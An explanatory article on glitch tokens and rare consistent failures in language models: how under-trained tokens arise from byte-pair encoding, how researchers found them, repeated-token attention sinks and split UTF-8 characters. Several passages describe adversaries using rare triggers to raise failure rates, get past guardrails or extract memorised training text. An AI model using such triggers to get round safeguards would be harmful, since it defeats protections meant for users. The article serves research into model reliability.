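# Rare inputs that make language models fail: how they arise, how they are found, and what they say about trust in a model

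## What a rare but consistent failure is

In early 2023, when users asked ChatGPT to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that this happened however often they regenerated the answer.

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a great deal of text, to predict how a text continues. Most of its failures, such as wrong dates and arithmetic errors, turn up across many kinds of request, so testers find them early. A rare consistent failure happens nearly every time a particular input occurs, but that input is very unlikely to occur. In the Magikarp failure, for example, almost nobody typed the string, but those who did reliably got the wrong word.

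### Tokens, embeddings and sampling

A language model processes text as tokens rather than individual letters. A tokenizer first splits the text into these units, which come from a fixed vocabulary of whole words, parts of words, single bytes, and occasionally long, odd strings that were frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with the smallest units and merges neighbouring pairs according to rules learned from a body of text until no rule applies. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 models shared a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", with its leading space. OpenAI gives a total of 201,088 tokens for the tokenizer of its more recent gpt-oss models.

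The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers fixed during training, and works with those numbers from there on. Two strings that look alike may have dissimilar embeddings, or even split into different numbers of tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model describes "fort awesome" as an icon library but "fortawesome" as a game about building forts.

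A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that makes a model respond inconsistently with its input. The main cause is under-training, which means the token occurred rarely or never in the model's training text. The two terms are not synonyms, and counts vary widely with the test used. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for tokens to which a model assigns a probability below 1 percent even when almost nothing else would fit the prompt, and they typically confirmed 0.1 to 1 percent of a vocabulary. Tang and colleagues tested whether models could repeat each token, spell it, and count its characters. They treated a single miss as a failure and flagged 12 to 20 percent of tokens. Language models are known to be bad at counting characters, but tokens that failed only that task made up at most 30 percent of those flagged, so dropping it would not close the gap. The larger figure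 probably includes many tokens that no ordinary user would notice were broken.

Output works token by token as well. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If z(i) is the score of token i and T the temperature, the probability of drawing i is

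exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

so that a high T evens out the chances and a low T concentrates them on the top scorer. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the top scorer, and the same input should always produce the same output.

### The overall failure rate

Since most systems do draw at random, one input can fail on one occasion and succeed on the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore work with the *elicitation probability* of an input, the chance that an output sampled in response to it shows some specified behaviour. Call this p(x) for an input x. Let D(x) be the input distribution, meaning how often x occurs among the requests in a given setting. The overall failure rate is then

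F = Σₓ D(x) · p(x)

where the sum runs over every possible input. F is the chance that the next request, whatever it turns out to be, ends in the failure.

Both factors depend on choices that are easy to leave unstated. An elicitation probability applies to one version of one model. When asked to repeat the token " Smartstocks", ChatGPT at first answered "Followers", a couple of weeks later "406", and later still it stalled after the opening quotation mark. As for D(x), almost any prompt longer than a sentence or two is unique when compared character by character, so nearly all inputs are rare in the strict sense. The relevant frequency is that of a whole class of inputs that share a trigger, the part that reliably brings the behaviour out. This is one reason Rumbelow and Watkins put their tokens into twelve differently worded requests.

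A term D(x) · p(x) can be small because people rarely send the input, or because the input rarely produces the failure. The literature does not always distinguish these cases. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study small models at temperature 0, where p(x) can only be 0 or 1. There, F is the share of inputs that fail, and an output is rare only because the inputs that lead to it are rare. In a stricter sense, a rare output is one that is unlikely even for a fixed input.

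### Two chatbots with the same failure rate

Suppose one chatbot fails whenever a request contains a certain odd string, which happens in one request out of ten million, and never fails otherwise. Suppose a tenth of the requests to another chatbot ask it to summarise the same standard email, and one in a million of those summaries contains an invented threat. The figures below follow from the formula and from two of the measures that Jones and colleagues define. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n requests gets one sampled answer. The behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, here one half.

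| | Odd string | Standard email |
|---|---|---|
| D(x) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 |
| p(x) | 1 | 1 in a million |
| Overall failure rate F | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Aggregate risk over 10 million requests | 63% | 63% |
| Behaviour frequency | 1 in 10 million | 0 |
| Failure rate if every request is the failing input | 1 | 1 in a million |

A test on 10,000 requests drawn from ordinary traffic will almost certainly miss both failures; the chance of catching either is about 0.1 percent. To find the threat, testers can keep sampling responses to the standard email, and after about 700,000 samples they have an even chance of having seen it. This takes a lot of computation but no insight. If they have a specific output in mind, they can skip the sampling, since Jones and colleagues point out that one pass through the model is enough to compute its probability. More samples from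 the same 10,000 requests won't reveal the failure caused by the odd string, because p(x) is zero for every one of them, so somebody has to think of the string. Sometimes it is possible to try every candidate, as Rumbelow and Watkins did when they put all 50,257 tokens to a GPT-3 model, but there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens from the same vocabulary.

Once a user has run into the failure, the odd string becomes easier to investigate, because a developer can paste it in and see what the user saw. A developer who re-runs the email sees a good summary and may well close the ticket.

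The odd string is also far easier to exploit. An attacker can't raise the failure rate above the largest p(x) by choosing inputs. Sending only the standard email raises the rate tenfold, to one in a million, whereas an attacker who knows the odd string can raise it ten-millionfold, to certainty.

A developer can fix the odd string's failure by blocking the string or having the tokenizer split it differently, without changing the rest of the system. The email contains nothing to block, so the remedies are to shift the model's probabilities, check summaries before they go out, or lower the temperature. Lowering the temperature removes most one-in-a-million outputs because they generally depend on an unlikely token. It doesn't fix the odd string's failure, which is already the most likely output.

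Real cases often fall between these extremes, and it can be hard to tell where. Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, reported that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, answered prompts nobody had written when it was sent the words "see the below" followed by a dash on its own line. Pollak, in *What Claude saw below*, tried this and on the first attempt got the sensible reply that nothing had arrived. One normal reply is compatible with any elicitation probability below 1. Pollak also typed the dash on the same line as the words, so the two may not have been testing the same input x. Repeated sampling is the only way to settle such questions from outside the model, so a post like Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026), based on sending punctuation to the model 649 times, is better evidence than a screenshot.

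### Unforeseen, but not random

Rumbelow told a reporter for Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* that she and Watkins were interested in "why models behave unpredictably". The failure was unpredictable in the sense that nobody had documented it before, and neither developers nor users had much reason to try the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" until someone came across it. But it was not random. Anyone who had tried the string once could predict the next answer, whereas nobody can predict what poem ChatGPT will write when asked for one.

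Some of these tokens produced varying output even at temperature 0, where output should not vary. Asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", a GPT-3 model replied "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that no continuation was clearly the most probable, so tiny rounding errors decided between them. Whether this failure counts as consistent depends on how one specifies the behaviour. The elicitation probability is close to 1 for "does not repeat the string" but about a half for "mentions a banana". It is safer to fix the behaviour before estimating anything, and to choose one that a user would complain about.

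### Reasons to care, and the case against

People who think rare but consistent failures matter tend to give one of three reasons, and evidence could weaken each one.

Heavy use makes rare events happen. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployed models that might process billions of queries a day. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, might fail thousands of times in testing and still work after a million attempts. This arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how often the failing inputs occur in use, and some strings may never occur. It also doesn't show how serious a failure is, because F counts a wrong word and a recipe for chlorine gas as one failure each.

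An attacker can also choose the rare input. D(x) describes what people happen to send, and it changes when someone has a reason to send something else. Wu and Hilton's main motivation is that inputs that are very rare in training can become much more likely when the distribution shifts, especially when an adversary chooses the shift. Land and Bartolo apply the point to under-trained tokens, which could break applications or help a user get past a model's guardrails. They think the problem is more pressing now that models retrieve and process outside data. It is still an open question what the attacker gains. Making a chatbot say "distribute" benefits nobody, so the concern holds only if some triggers produce responses useful to the sender.

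The remaining reason is that an odd failure might be evidence about how the model generalises, and so about inputs that nobody has tried. Watkins told Vice that the GPT-3 model would have repeated "streamer dot" or "streamer clot" perfectly, yet it answered "StreamerBot" with an insult. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, measured this contrast in GPT-J, an openly available model with nearly the same vocabulary. Given three worked examples of copying, GPT-J repeated 100 out of 100 English words and 100 out of 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 out of 85 anomalous tokens. Anyone who had seen only the 200 trials with words and nonsense strings would have concluded that it could copy anything. But the nonsense strings also suggest a less worrying explanation. They were new as wholes but presumably consisted of well-trained tokens, so the copying skill may have been perfectly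 general and only lacked usable input when the tokens were anomalous. If so, these failures give less reason to expect failures of a different kind than they would if the copying skill itself had failed to generalise.

The opposing view is that these failures are curiosities with little practical importance. The blogger Coagulopath, writing about people who type "hi" to a chatbot hundreds of times, remarks that a real user has no reason to do this except to probe the model. Users also have little reason to ask a chatbot to repeat the name of a Reddit account. The known cases don't look hard to remove, either. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* says that such tokens are easy to identify and remove from the tokenizer, and by 14 February 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins had noted that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched. But Watkins had told Vice before the patch that a fix of this sort would not solve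 the root of the problem.

Somebody writing software could easily type "fortawesome", so the sceptics' assumption that only testers send strange strings is one of their weaker points. Tang and colleagues mention product names, database fields and code identifiers as places where such strings turn up. They also say that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, but this claim needs some care. Their source for Opus 5 is Hruss's post, whose trigger is three common words and a dash, and their source for GPT-6 is a bug report about an endless repetition loop. Both are evidence that current models still misbehave on particular inputs, but neither shows that a bad vocabulary entry is the cause. If it is not, removing entries from the tokenizer will not help.

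## Tokens a model was hardly trained on

Some rare failures come from a bad vocabulary entry, and their cause is fairly well understood. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model, usually from a separate and smaller body of text. Some entries may therefore appear too rarely in training for the model to learn how to handle them.

### How byte-pair encoding makes a vocabulary

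Byte-pair encoding counts how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. For example, a tiny sample might contain an invented forum username, "zupo", ten times, "up" five times and "upon" four times. The starting units would be the letters z, u, p, o and n.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | How the three words now split |
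|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + p | 19 | up | z·up·o, up, up·o·n |
| 2 | up + o | 14 | upo | z·upo, up, upo·n |
| 3 | z + upo | 10 | zupo | zupo, up, upo·n |
| 4 | upo + n | 4 | upon | zupo, up, upon |

The finished vocabulary has nine entries, and two of them could cause trouble later. The token "upo" was a necessary step towards the longer ones, but after the fourth merge every instance of it in the sample is part of a longer token. It stays in the vocabulary because byte-pair encoding doesn't delete anything. (The single letters no longer occur on their own in the sample either, but they will somewhere in any larger text.) The token "zupo" is useful only if the model is trained on the forum where zupo posts. If the developers leave that forum out, the token will never appear in the training data.

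GPT-2's vocabulary has many leftovers like "upo". The forum post *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* lists several, including " practition", a fragment of "practitioner" that rarely appears alone except in misspellings. Most of the fragments in the post behave normally, but some, including " practition", start to behave abnormally once their count falls below about 15. Token numbers can help locate such fragments. Byte-pair encoding numbers tokens roughly in the order it creates them, so a fragment that serves only as a step toward a longer token often has the number just before it. For example, " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* proposes using the gaps between these numbers to flag suspicious tokens without access to the model or its training data.

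### When the two bodies of text differ

If a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model causes bad tokens, then training on different text with the same vocabulary should change the number of bad tokens. Land and Bartolo tested several pairs of models that allow this comparison.

| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
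| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 of 999 tested |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 tested |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 of 993 tested |

GPT-NeoX was trained on The Pile, the same text collection used to build its vocabulary, which left only ten confirmed bad tokens. OLMo borrowed that vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has 178. The models in each pair also differ in size and other respects, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but in both pairs the model with the borrowed vocabulary has more bad tokens. " SolidGoldMagikarp" itself is on the confirmed list for GPT-J but not on the one for GPT-2.

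The two texts can differ in mundane ways. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), an account of training a model with 120 billion parameters, describes a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens in which a large group never occurred in the training text. These included tokens for the native digits of Indian scripts, tabs and Windows line endings. Land and Bartolo also found untrained tokens for tabs and carriage returns in GPT-2, and suspect that the developers normalised the training text but that the same step is not applied when the model is in use. An untrained tab token is arguably worse than an untrained username token, because anyone who pastes in a spreadsheet will send tabs.

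*From Where Words Come* (2026) reports that variable names and parts of them make up 44 percent of the under-trained tokens it studied in StarCoder2, a model for programming. The paper attributes this to tokenizers that overfit to large code repositories. A name that one huge project uses thousands of times can enter the vocabulary even if nobody else uses it.

### What happens to the embedding

A model uses embeddings twice. It looks up an input embedding for each token it reads, and it compares its internal state with an output embedding for each token it might write. Call the internal state h and the output embedding of token i u(i). The score of token i is then the dot product u(i) · h. Training adjusts the output embeddings at every position in the text, and with plain gradient descent the change to u(i) is

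−η · (p(i) − y(i)) · h

where η is the step size, p(i) is the probability the model gave to token i, and y(i) is 1 if token i really came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, y(i) is always 0, so every step moves its embedding away from h. All the absent tokens get pushed in much the same direction, away from the model's average internal state, and they keep moving until their probabilities are close to zero. In effect the model learns never to write them.

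A training step changes the input embedding rows only for tokens that occur in that step's text. The row for a token that never occurs keeps its random starting values, unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks the row towards zero by multiplying every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step.

If a token is absent from the training data, a model with separate input and output embeddings reads it as a small, meaningless vector and learns to avoid writing it. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning that it uses one matrix for both input and output. The output updates therefore change the token's vector even though the model never reads the token during training. When a user types the token, the model reads a vector that training has shaped only to keep the token from being written.

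The evidence for this account is good. OLMo's training text is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare their measurements of its embeddings with the number of times each token occurred, and the two were strongly correlated across ten orders of magnitude. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test. Many vocabularies have an entry for each of the 256 possible values of a byte, but UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, never uses 13 of them. In Qwen3.8-27B, the typical embedding has a length of 0.93, while rows that exist only as padding have a length of about 0.23. Exactly the 13 unused bytes still have embeddings of about the padding length, and every other byte in the upper half of the range has clearly had plenty of training. The same 13 were untrained in the three other models the paper examined.

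Those 13 tokens are about as untrained as a token can be, but they hardly matter, because an untrained token causes practical problems only if someone can type it, and no valid text contains these.

### The discovery in 2023

Rumbelow and Watkins found broken tokens by accident while working on a method for generating prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. They were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The method searches the space of embeddings, so they wanted to know how that space was organised. They sorted the tokens with k-means clustering, which divides points into groups, each around a centroid, the average position of its members.

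Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token closest to each group's centroid, expecting a typical member that would show what the group was about. The same few strings kept coming up for different groups, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", and often the string didn't belong to the group whose centroid it was closest to. They first guessed that these tokens had the shortest embeddings, which was wrong. Their next guess was that the tokens lay near the centroid of the whole vocabulary, and this held for two of the three models they examined. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the overall centroid, while the average token is 1.003 away.

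Web searches didn't explain the strings, so they asked ChatGPT and got the replies that made the tokens famous. They then asked davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model that let them set the temperature to 0, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. Simple pattern matching ruled out all but a few thousand. They had ChatGPT copy out the rest in lists of fifty, which left 374.

Of these, Rumbelow and Watkins judged 241 to be "merely confused". For example, ChatGPT repeats "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics", though it can produce the fragments if the user keeps trying. This fault is much milder, since the model has evidently read the token correctly and only tends to complete the word. They called the other 133 or so "truly weird", and later additions brought that list to 141. They acknowledged that the category had no sharp boundary.

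Rumbelow and Watkins gave the weird tokens to davinci-instruct-beta in twelve phrasings of the same request, with small differences such as "can" or "could" and single or double quotation marks. Sometimes the model replied that it couldn't hear or that the user wasn't authorised. It often substituted another word, such as "dog" for " DevOnline", or another weird token, such as "SpaceEngineers" for "EStreamFrame". It swore at the user when asked for "?????-?????-". It also spelled out unrelated words, such as "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" for "SpaceEngineers". Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15 percent of the many thousands of replies they generated contained " newcom", an ordinary token that the model could repeat without trouble, and they couldn't explain why.

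The failure itself was more consistent than the particular wrong answers. Only two tokens gave the same wrong answer under all twelve phrasings, including " Dragonbound", which always produced "Deity".

Rumbelow and Watkins gave two GPT-2 models the same three-example copying test as GPT-J.

| Model | Anomalous tokens | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
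| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-J is the largest of the three and copies ordinary text perfectly, yet it did no better on the anomalous tokens than the smallest. Its separate output embeddings may have hurt its performance, as a reader of the post suggested, and so may its training text, which differed more from the text used to build the vocabulary. Neither factor can explain the gap between the two GPT-2 models, which both have tied embeddings and were trained on the same text. Part of that gap presumably reflects GPT2-small's weaker copying in general, since it also failed on 18 of the 100 ordinary words, but much of it remains unexplained.

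### Where the strings came from

Many of the strings look like scraps of text from pages that no developer would choose for training a language model. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "inventoryQuantity" probably come from the back ends of online shops. "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" is the text of a row of buttons on the text-sharing site Pastebin, run together without spaces. " UCHIJ" comes from Minecraft crash reports, which use a letter for each stage of loading an add-on (U for unloaded, C for constructed and so on) and so repeat the sequence for every add-on listed.

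The tokens " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " Smartstocks" and " Adinida" are the names of users of r/counting, a section of Reddit where people count upwards together, one number per post. The most prolific user was davidjl123, with 163,477 posts according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, which also records GPT-4 misreading " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Names repeated that often were bound to enter a vocabulary, but threads of consecutive numbers are also the kind of text that someone cleaning a training set would remove.

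Nobody outside OpenAI can check the original training text, but OpenWebText is an open re-creation of it. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of the 141 weird tokens never occur in a sample of nine billion tokens from OpenWebText.

The 141 weird tokens are strings that failed a repetition test, and under-training explains most of the list but not all of it. The token ".[" is on the list, yet it appears in 20,604 of the 20,610 archive files that make up OpenWebText, mostly because Wikipedia puts its reference numbers after full stops. Lack of exposure therefore can't explain its failure. A likelier explanation is that a request to repeat punctuation inside quotation marks is itself confusing. GPT-3 had also learned something about " gmaxwell", the username of a Bitcoin developer. When asked for associated words, a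 GPT-3 model gave "Cryptocurrency", "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin".

### What the position of a token explains

Many early explanations were geometrical because the discovery started with tokens near a centroid. One reader pointed Rumbelow and Watkins to hubness, a known effect in spaces with many dimensions, in which a few points are the nearest neighbours of many others and tend to lie near the centre. Hubness explains why the same strings kept coming up for unrelated groups, but not why those particular tokens were near the centre or why they would make a model insult people.

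A more ambitious argument tried to derive the failure from the position. Suppose the output embedding of a token lies inside the cloud formed by the others, so that it is a weighted average of them:

u(0) = a₁u(1) + … + aₙu(n), where the weights a are positive and add up to 1.

Taking the dot product of both sides with h shows that the token's score is the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the token can never score higher than every other token, and at temperature 0 no prompt can make the model write it.

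The mathematics is sound, but it is hard to tell how many tokens it applies to. One test on GPT-J's embeddings used 3 million random directions in place of h, and 510 tokens never had the top score, including 85 of the 133 weird ones. When random embeddings replaced the learned ones, every token had the top score at least 16 times. But the 510 also included 72 of the first 93 entries in the vocabulary, which are letters, digits and common punctuation marks that GPT-J writes without difficulty. Random directions are evidently a poor guide to the internal states that a model reaches in practice. The test also probably used GPT-J's input embeddings, and if so, it had little bearing on what GPT-J can write, because the model has a separate output matrix.

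GPT2-xl is the main counterexample to any explanation based on closeness to the centroid. Its tokens nearest the centroid are everyday ones such as " It" and " That". The anomalous tokens still make the model fail, though they are about as far out as any in the vocabulary, at around 3.3 compared with an average of 1.84. Even GPT2-small fits the pattern less well than it first appeared to, since four of the twenty tokens farthest from its centroid are on the list of 141, including "inventoryQuantity" and "natureconservancy". *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes under-trained tokens as geometrically isolated, which fits GPT2-xl but hardly fits GPT-J, where they are crowded together near the centroid.

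Rumbelow and Watkins suggested a simpler explanation, that most anomalous embeddings stay close to their starting values and that models differ because developers initialise them differently. This fits GPT-J particularly well. Nearly all the tokens nearest its centroid are between 0.062 and 0.065 away from it, and small random vectors in thousands of dimensions also have almost identical lengths. Tied embeddings complicate this explanation for the GPT-2 models, because output updates also move the absent tokens. On this view, missing training causes both the odd position and the odd behaviour, and the position doesn't cause the behaviour.

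### Why "distribute"?

Missing training explains why ChatGPT couldn't repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", but not why it answered "distribute" every time. Chance probably determined the word. The random numbers in an untrained embedding still form a vector with some direction, and the model processes the token according to whatever meaning that direction has.

Two observations support this. When a reader of the follow-up post asked text-davinci-003, another GPT-3 model, for words associated with " SolidGoldMagikarp", the answers included "Disperse", "Allocate", "Circulate" and "Divide". The model treated the string as a word for handing things out, even in a task that didn't involve repetition, rather than just being stuck on one wrong output. *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a thread, reports that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 both reliably answered "distribute",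 text-davinci-002 reliably answered "disperse", and code-davinci-002 often said one or the other. OpenAI's other instruction-following models of the time behaved very differently. Models that share an ancestor would inherit the same leftover numbers, which is why the thread could use the token to guess which models were related.

A few of the stand-in words may be less random. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and at one point " Smartstocks" as "406". Both tokens are usernames of people who spent years posting numbers on r/counting, so a few of the forum's posts may have remained in the training data after it was cleaned.

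At least some of the drama in the stranger replies came from the question rather than the tokens. One reader gave text-davinci-003 the weird tokens as examples of a coded language and asked for a sentence in it. The model produced a boast from a "powerful being" that could distribute its code across the universe. When the reader sent the same kind of prompt without the tokens, the model described a sentient being striving to reach its highest potential.

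### Varying answers at temperature 0

Rumbelow and Watkins blamed rounding errors for the varying answers at temperature 0. These errors arise because computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server that splits up the work differently from one request to the next can therefore get slightly different scores. This also happens with ordinary prompts. One user reported that, on such prompts, the probabilities of likely tokens in OpenAI's GPT-3 service varied by around 1 percent between calls.

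The wobble normally has no effect. If the best candidate has a probability of 60 percent and the runner-up has 20 percent, a 1 percent change in either leaves their order intact. If they have 30.1 and 29.9 percent, the same change can swap them, and the two replies then diverge because each new token depends on those before it. So the explanation works only if weird tokens produce near-ties more often than normal ones do. That is plausible when the input contains no usable information about what to say, but it is still a guess. One could check it by looking at the top two probabilities where the replies diverge.

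### Later models

OpenAI has changed its vocabulary since the discovery, but newer vocabularies also contain glitch tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (January 2025) presents examples catalogued over a day or so in two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Willison (2025), in a link post with the same title, picks out " Nameeee", which the models treated sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression. In 2026, Tang and colleagues found glitch tokens across ten models with six families of tokenizer.

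GPT-5 is the most informative case. OpenAI doesn't publish its weights, but it uses the same family of vocabulary as gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, so researchers can use the open model's embeddings to find strings to try on GPT-5. In September 2025 this approach found an Abkhaz word for "population". Asked to repeat it, GPT-5 answered with a word for "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. This is much closer to the right answer than "distribute", because GPT-5 had learned roughly what the token meant but got the language wrong.

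The embeddings in gpt-oss don't fit the usual account of under-training very well. Some form a cluster of very short embeddings, as expected for tokens that never occurred. But other rare tokens have long embeddings, as do common English words such as " accordingly" and " code". Many of these rare tokens are pieces of Abkhaz, or Chinese phrases from lottery and pornography sites. If gpt-oss had never seen them, weight decay should have shrunk their embeddings along with those of the other unused tokens. Zhang and colleagues also warn that embedding length tracks frequency only up to a point that varies from model to model, so length alone doesn't show how much training a token has had.

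In a more direct test, GPT-5 had to translate each of about fifty of the Chinese tokens and name the language, four times per token. Of the 49 tokens with published results, it got 18 right every time, 19 wrong every time, and 12 right only some of the time. Claude 4, the control, was always right, so the phrases themselves aren't obscure. GPT-5 could hardly have translated tokens that never appeared in its training text, so at least some of this material must have been there. The tokens that the models recognised also tended to have more hits on the code-hosting site GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.448). GitHub holds both spam and lists of banned phrases for content filters, so GPT-5 may have learned some of its pornographic vocabulary from those lists, though the phrases with more hits on GitHub are probably more common elsewhere on the web too.

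These results make it hard to divide a vocabulary into trained and untrained tokens. Tokens vary in how much training they received, and one in the middle of the range may work for one task and fail at another. The context in which a token occurred can also matter. *SmartyHeaderCode*, which catalogued anomalous tokens in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, suggests that many of them fail because the prompt looks nothing like the contexts in which they appeared in training. The token "innitus", for example, probably always followed a "t", as the end of "tinnitus". It may have appeared many times in GPT-4's training data, but never between quotation marks.

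## Ordinary content in unusual arrangements

A model can also fail on tokens that were common in its training text if they appear in an uncommon arrangement. No single token causes these failures, so checking the vocabulary one token at a time cannot find them.

### One word, a thousand times

Language models are bad at repeating one word for a long time. In one run, LLaMA-1, an openly available model from Meta, drifted from repeating "poem" to "poetry", "rhymes" and "rhyming". In another, it went from "poem" to an essay on the Industrial Revolution in the United States. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to attention, the part of a model that lets each token draw information from the tokens before it.

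Each layer of a model has many attention heads working side by side. For the token at position i, a head computes a score s(i, j) for every position j up to and including i, and mixes the contributions v(j) from those positions in the proportions

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so they can't all be zero. When nothing in the text is relevant, most of the weight typically goes to the first token. Researchers call such a position an attention sink because it draws attention regardless of its content and adds little to the result. Earlier work had linked these sinks to fluent output.

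A model can use the first token as a sink only if its computation identifies that token. Yona and colleagues describe how LLaMA-2 does this. In the first attention layer, the heads give the current token a low score and any other tokens higher scores. The first token has nothing before it, so all its attention goes to itself, which leaves a recognisable mark on its internal state. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this mark by adding very large values to that state, and these values attract attention in later layers.

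Long repetition interferes with the marking. Suppose k ordinary tokens come before n copies of one word. In the first layer every copy contributes the same v, because LLaMA-2 uses position only in computing the scores. If all the scores lie between −c and c, the share of the last copy's attention that goes to the ordinary tokens is at most

(k/n) · exp(2c)

and this shrinks towards zero as n grows. The rest goes to identical copies, so the mixture gets closer and closer to v, which is exactly what a word with nothing before it would receive. The model therefore marks the copies as first tokens, and the text fills up with false sinks. This took about 450 copies in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in a model from the French company Mistral and 4,000 in Llama 3.

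There is strong evidence that the same neurons produce the true sink and the false ones. When Yona and colleagues set the output of these neurons to zero, the large values shrank for both the first token and the repeated words. Because different heads in LLaMA-2 handle different groups of tokens, the account also predicts that two different tokens from one group should create a false sink without any repetition. The pair "Sch Com" did this, with internal states far larger than those of ordinary tokens.

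The evidence that false sinks cause wrong output is weaker. In the published examples, a patch that holds the neuron at its normal value kept the model repeating the word as asked, and it changed no benchmark score by more than two points, but there is no count of how often it works. Some words, such as "dust", don't create sinks in LLaMA-2 however often they occur. The first-layer details also seem specific to LLaMA-2, and the newest model in the study is Llama 3, from 2024.

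Repetition first attracted notice in 2023, when Nasr and colleagues reported that it could make ChatGPT output memorised training text. Yona and colleagues say they can't yet explain why false sinks would lead to this. Their own example of memorised output is weak. After fifty copies of "as", the open model Pythia described 3D printing in terms that resemble a web page in its training data, but the wording is different, and almost any short introduction to 3D printing would mention slicing a digital model into layers.

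### Characters cut in half

Many tokenizers apply byte-pair encoding to bytes, ignoring character boundaries. In UTF-8, a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and a Chinese character three, so these vocabularies include tokens that start or stop partway through a character. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 of them. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a byte-level vocabulary smaller than Unicode must either be unable to encode some text or allow invalid sequences. Developers therefore can't easily drop single-byte tokens, but they could exclude longer fragments by forbidding merges across character boundaries.

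Land and Bartolo found that some fragments are under-trained. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, looked for failures among the well-trained ones. A fragment can occur only next to a token that completes its character, and its stray bytes may belong to many unrelated characters. The researchers suspected that the model relies heavily on the neighbouring token to interpret a fragment, and so fails when that neighbour is unfamiliar.

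To test this they paired fragments that complete each other but come from different writing systems. For example, the string "ट能" joins a letter of the Devanagari script to a Chinese character, and takes six bytes:

E0 A4 9F E8 83 BD

The tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 splits this string after the second byte, so the first token holds two thirds of the first character, and the second token holds the remaining third and the whole second character. When a user asked what the string meant, the model described a symbol with an unreadable first character. When the string was split after the third byte, between the two characters, the model correctly said that they came from different writing systems and that the first was a Devanagari consonant.

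Jang and colleagues tested up to 100 such pairs on each of five models, at temperature 0. They used Land and Bartolo's measures to rank the tokens in each vocabulary by how well trained they were, and used only the better-trained half. For every pair of fragments, they also made a comparison pair from complete tokens of almost the same rank. They counted a pair as a failure only if the model couldn't reproduce it with any of four prompts, one of which asked for the output of a short Python program that printed usernames.

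| Model | Fragment pairs that failed | Complete-token pairs that failed | Same text as the fragment pairs, cut between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

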